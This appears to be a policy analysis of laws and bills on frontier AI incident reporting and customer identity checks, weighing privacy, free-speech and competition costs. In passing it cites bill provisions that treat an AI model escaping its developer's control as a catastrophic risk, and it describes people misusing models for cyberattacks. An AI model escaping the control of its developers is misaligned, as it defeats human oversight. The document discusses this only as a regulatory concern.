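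Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. LawAI considers most of the law's thresholds too high. For example, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and a harm counts as catastrophic only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

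SB 53 also does little to warn other companies. An incident report needs to contain only a few basic facts, and the state cannot share it with other developers whose models may have the same weakness. The public sees only a yearly summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but normally gives developers 72 hours to report. Both states regulate providers but let them decide which checks to run on customers.

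Suppose a customer spends a month asking a model for help breaking into hospitals. The provider notices, blocks the requests and closes the account before any hospital is harmed. Under the precursor rules, a chemical seller who stopped a comparable order would have 24 hours to report it, even though the sale never went through. SB 53 would not require the model provider to report anything, because nobody was hurt. LawAI says it is unclear whether near misses must be reported in the EU.

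Model providers might not have to report even a successful attack. In 2025, Anthropic discovered a spying campaign that had broken into a small number of organisations. The Code of Practice might require a report of a similar campaign today, if attacks carried out with a model's help count as breaches related to the model. SB 53 would require one only if the damage reached its thresholds. Both regimes are meant to inform regulators about dangerous models, so a report need not identify the attacker.

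California may tighten its rules, because an executive order directs state agencies to recommend changes. LawAI proposes requiring reports of near misses and of attacks by models, whether or not they cause harm. It would also apply the duty to developers instead of to models above the 10²⁶ threshold, which more efficient training will make obsolete. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look. Sellers of explosives precursors already have a similar duty. Such a duty would probably improve incident reporting more than a shorter deadline would.

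### Would the pending bills require customer checks?

The leading bill in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*), it would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with stricter duties for larger companies. The duties listed do not include checking customers.

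The bill's reporting duty would be wider than California's. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control over the model, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. This would give the government clearer authority than it had in June, but only for a much graver danger than the one Anthropic says it faced.

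Anthropic has pitched a bill to US lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, one that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge.

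Anthropic's proposed bill would rule out a repeat of the June order, in which one official shut down a model with a letter, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that. The bill's requirement for a judge would protect users as well as the company, but it could be slow in an emergency. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the duties on developers, which include testing, safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports to the Commerce Department, but not identifying customers.

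The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026), a narrower bill, takes some account of users. It would require reports of near misses that a developer's safeguards did nothing to prevent, including cases where serious harm was likely and was avoided only because the user lacked the ability or intention to cause it. A developer could hardly judge this without learning something about the user, but the near miss would trigger the report, not suspicion of the user.

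| Measure | What it mainly regulates | Duty to check customers |
|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Customers' access to two named models | In effect, yes, by nationality |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a model with systemic risk | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A provider that signs it | No; vetted access is one option |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The provider of a model | No |
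| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The provider, with duties that depend on its size | None among the main duties its sponsors list |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest providers | None reported |
| China's draft export rules | The model, and who may hold or run it abroad | None reported for ordinary foreign users |

Some of these laws could still lead to customer checks indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. If a company chooses to promise in its plan that it will verify everyone who uses its most dangerous model, it can face a penalty for failing to do so. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

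Audits could have a similar effect. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that evaluators would judge whether a company reduces catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that a very capable hacking model fails this test if anyone with a credit card can use it. But evaluators might disagree about which checks are good enough, and a smaller company not subject to the full audit could sell a similar model without any checks.

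In November, Representative Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues report that her version would widen incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

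## What would the duties cost in privacy, speech and competition?

Most existing and proposed laws on model providers do not require providers to check their customers. Legislators who want to add that duty will meet objections about privacy, free speech and competition. The strength of those objections depends largely on how many customers the duty would cover. A broad duty would make providers identify all their API customers and monitor their requests, while a narrow one would apply only to customers who want a restricted capability, such as help with writing exploits.

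### What can leak from an identity check?

An identity check usually produces a record that someone could steal. In September 2026, IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car rental firms, retailers and cannabis dispensaries, acknowledged that an outsider may have copied customer data from its cloud platform. According to Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026), a criminal marketplace had been offering scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, along with 10 million identity cards and 3 million travel documents. Krebs (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that the scans included the US defence secretary's licence.

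In November, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan and four other companies, including Persona, which checks documents for Anthropic. They demanded detailed answers about how the companies manage and protect people's data (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). The September breach shows how much data one such company can lose at once, though it isn't evidence of how well Persona protects its own files.

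Another reported leak is less certain. Researchers linked an unprotected database with roughly a billion sensitive records to the verification company IDMerit, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*. IDMerit says it found no compromised customer data and suggests that the original report was an extortion attempt.

Under a policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic may ask users for an identity document, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, which they could not change as they would a stolen password. A spokesperson said these requests applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks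 for Claude* (2026) reports that the verification company Persona must delete the images within limits that Anthropic sets, but may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

The best reply to the privacy concern is that a provider can check a document without keeping it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, warned that companies facing audits would keep copies to prove they had done the checks. It wanted the 2024 cloud proposal to require companies to promptly destroy the documents that Americans showed to prove their status. A provider could instead record that it verified a document and how, as sellers of explosives precursors do.

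The provider might not need to see the document. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for digital credentials that protect privacy. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge verification, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A bank could certify that a customer is a real adult whom it has screened against sanctions lists, and the model provider would learn only that. If the customer later attacked a hospital, the police could use a court order to get the customer's name from the bank.

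This seems promising because the bank already has the passport, so nobody creates a new collection of scans. But customers can't do it yet with OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that matter most here. OpenAI rejects digital identity cards and Anthropic rejects mobile driving licences, probably because both find a physical document harder to fake.

### Who can read the requests?

A customer's requests can reveal much more than a passport does, and an identity check links those requests to a name. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that US investigators have served warrants on OpenAI and xAI for users' conversations. Companies also contact the police themselves. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that a Florida woman faced charges in October 2026 after Anthropic's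 system flagged her conversations and the company alerted the police.

The main American limit on such disclosures is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communications or remote computing to the public from giving the government information about their customers, unless the government has legal process such as a warrant, the customer consents or a narrow exception applies. CDT argued that the 2024 cloud proposal would have forced companies to break this law by requiring them to report customers' names, payment details and network addresses without a subpoena or court order.

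Salgado and Litt (2024) made the same argument in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, adding that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. The department never finished the rule, so no court decided the point. CDT did not think the duties to identify customers and keep records broke the Act. The legal problem was automatic reporting, and Congress could solve it by writing an exception.

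The Act probably covers AI companies as well. Pfefferkorn argues that requests and answers are the contents of electronic communications, since courts have treated exchanges between people and websites that way for over 20 years. The warrant application to OpenAI cited the Act, though she concedes the agent may have copied his usual wording. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a legal panel that also thought the Act likely applies to many chatbots.

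If so, the reporting duty that seems best for dangerous models would need new legislation in the United States. The Act lets a provider volunteer information in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This exception would cover someone about to attack a school, but not someone in the early stages of a year-long plan, and probably not someone stealing hospital records. Congress has already made an exception for reports of child sexual abuse material and could make another for a short list of serious harms.

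The Constitution may also limit the duties Congress can impose. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant for a user's Google location history, even if it covers only two hours and the user shared it voluntarily (summarised in National Law Review, *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine*, 2026). Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, point out that the decision never mentions AI but undercuts the argument that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. Courts can also treat a company that searches on the government's orders as an agent of the government. A law that made providers search everyone's requests would therefore carry more constitutional risk than one that made them report what their staff had already found.

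Keeping customer data only briefly would reduce what a thief or an investigator could get. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warns that large stores of customer data attract both hackers and government demands. But deleting data quickly can also hide the early stages of an attack. Providers can't guarantee deletion either, because a court can order them to keep data. In a lawsuit involving the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely, and the obligation lasted until September 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most customers' requests within weeks and keep those from flagged accounts and restricted programmes for longer.

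The EU's GDPR also allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep them only as long as necessary. CDT argued that the cloud proposal conflicted with this principle, because companies would have had to keep every foreign customer's details for two years after the account closed or was last used. The EU requires precursor sellers to keep buyers' details for 18 months, so the principle doesn't rule out a fixed retention period set by law. But that law has to be European, because an American statute would not give a provider the same legal basis for keeping a French customer's passport details.

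Anonymity also harms some people. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that cloud companies may not bear enough of the social cost of letting customers stay anonymous. This is a good reason not to let providers alone decide whether to check customers' identities, but it supports checks mainly where anonymous misuse could do serious damage.

### How well does Cato's argument hold up?

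In a 2026 article, the Cato Institute breaks the case for AI customer checks into eight premises and disputes all but the first. The table shows how well each premise holds for a broad duty and for a narrow one.

| Premise | Cato's objection | Broad duty | Narrow duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Americans can generally trade freely and decide what records to keep | None; this is the starting point | Makes an exception for everyone | Makes an exception for a few |
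| 2. Some kinds of transaction are unusually risky | "Cyber-related" work has no clear boundary | Objection holds; most use is routine | Weaker; the provider has already defined what it restricts |
| 3. Other remedies are inadequate | Nobody has properly tested tougher penalties, better enforcement and better security | Mostly holds | Weaker against foreign attackers |
| 4. Knowing more about customers allows timely enforcement | Bank reports cost a lot and produce few investigations | Mostly holds | Untested |
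| 5. Companies can detect risky use precisely | Attackers and defenders may type the same request | Holds | Partly answered by evidence about the customer |
| 6. Companies won't collect too much or misuse it | The logs would be a target list for hackers | Holds | Holds; fewer records, but more sensitive ones |
| 7. Detection leads to enforcement | American subpoenas carry little weight abroad | Mostly holds | Weaker; the provider can end access itself |
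| 8. Enforcement serves the public | Agencies may pursue start-ups instead of difficult cases | Plausible but unproven | Less serious; fewer firms have the duty |

Cato's third and seventh objections weaken each other. If American courts can't reach foreign attackers, tougher penalties won't deter them, and a provider's refusal to give them access may be one of the few defences left. Better security is a stronger alternative, but small hospitals would take a long time to put it in place.

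On the fourth premise, Cato says that American bank reporting cost $59 billion in a year and generated 28 million reports but led to only 275 IRS investigations. The comparison is unfair because it counts every bank report but only one agency's investigations. Still, nobody has shown that the benefits of bank reporting justify its cost, and a broad AI duty would have the further problem that nearly all its alerts would be false.

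The fifth objection partly supports customer checks. Cato imagines a hospital's security tester and a ransomware criminal both asking a model to map the hospital's exposed services, and concedes that nobody could tell them apart without knowing more about them. Cato expects the criminal to lie, which is a fair objection if the provider only questions the customer. But the provider can also call the hospital and ask whether it hired the tester.

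The sixth objection is the most serious for a narrow duty. A restricted programme would collect descriptions of which companies are testing which systems, and a thief could learn more from those than from a million ordinary accounts. The provider could reduce the risk by confirming that a contract exists without keeping its details. Cato also fears that researchers and journalists will stop asking how exploits work if they know the government might read their requests. That seems plausible, although Cato has not measured how many would stop.

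Even Cato accepts that mandatory checks may make sense when a company gives selected partners early access to its most advanced systems. It therefore disagrees with supporters of a narrow duty mostly about how many customers and capabilities the duty should cover.

### When would limiting access be a prior restraint?

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a company that chooses to turn away customers does not violate it. A constitutional question arises when the government requires the company to turn them away. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

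The government can ban a publication outright only in extreme cases. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) interpret that case as allowing a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a lower court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how to make a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

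A licensing system has a better chance of surviving in court. It needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat government approval of API access or the release of weights as licensing, and probably to allow it with these safeguards. Lutnick's June order would have been hard to defend under this test if a court had found that it restricted speech, because he didn't explain in his letter why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would first have to persuade a judge, comes much closer to meeting the test.

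Courts haven't settled whether models or their answers count as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people can't read them. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1999 appeal ruling that protected an academic's encryption source code but not the version that only a computer could read. That ruling isn't binding, and the Supreme Court hasn't said whether it will hear a case about files for 3D-printed guns.

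A model's answers have a stronger claim to protection, because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A law requiring everyone to show a passport before using a model would be uncomfortably similar, although people would show it to a company rather than an official.

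Some precedents also favor the government. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code can be expressive but upheld restrictions aimed at what the code did. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. That decision was about protecting children, so it may not extend to adults who ask about computer security.

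A narrow duty could face a stricter test in court than a broad one. If the duty depends on the subject of a request, such as pathogens, a court may call it content-based and ask whether it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A duty to identify all customers might face an easier test because it applies regardless of subject, but it would burden far more innocent speech. The narrow duty still seems legally safer, because preventing mass-casualty attacks is about as compelling as a government interest can be and the duty wouldn't affect ordinary questions.

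### Who would pay, and who would lose access?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the Commerce Department that customer checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse at scale. This was a lobby group's opinion of a rule that never took effect. GAO's finding that compliance takes up a larger share of expenses at small banks than at large ones is better evidence, though it comes from another industry. In a hypothetical case, a compliance officer's salary of $100,000 a year would be 5% of revenue for a reseller with sales of $2 million. It would be 0.001% for a company with sales of $10 billion, although that company would need more than one officer.

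A narrow duty would not apply to resellers that offer no restricted capabilities. Resellers that do offer them could pay an outside company for each check instead of hiring staff, but this would give companies like IDScan more people's passport data. Exempting small firms would be simpler, but attackers would then know which firms don't have to check customers.

OpenAI's test of its Daybreak models provides the clearest measurement of what people lose. Individuals can apply for Blue access but not Red, and the general model with Blue access refused nearly all the advanced security requests that the specialised Red model completed. Independent researchers therefore miss most of this help unless they join an approved organisation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its rejections, so we can't tell how often they refuse legitimate work.

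Researchers in poorer countries may find the checks harder to pass. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Few of them would probably apply for hacking tools, but a skilled tester in a country with poor company records may struggle to prove that their small firm is real. Providers could accept a reference from a university or a national cybersecurity agency instead. Otherwise, they may refuse applicants from whole countries to save effort, much as banks have closed the accounts of whole categories of customers.

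Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, predicted that US allies would distrust a system that let Washington cut off AI customers without explaining its decisions. They cited French experts who warned that the cloud rules could "reinforce American dominance". The June 2026 order gave allied governments more reason for concern by barring their citizens from two leading models overnight. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. This arrangement would be fairer but would take much longer to set up.

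Several critics predict that customers will leave. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a group of technology trade associations warned that the cloud rule might discourage people from using American services, and Cato expects some researchers to switch to foreign or open-weight models. After Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, some users said online that they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*. People often threaten to leave a service and then stay, so this is weak evidence. Anthropic could measure the effect by comparing cancellation rates between users it asked for documents and similar users it didn't ask, but it doesn't appear to have published such figures.

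Customers could leave a model provider more easily than a cloud company. In 2024, three American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. If a broad duty drove many customers to switch to open-weight models, providers would detect less misuse. A narrow duty is less likely to do this, because most customers would never face a check, and those who need the newest capabilities would have a good reason to accept one.
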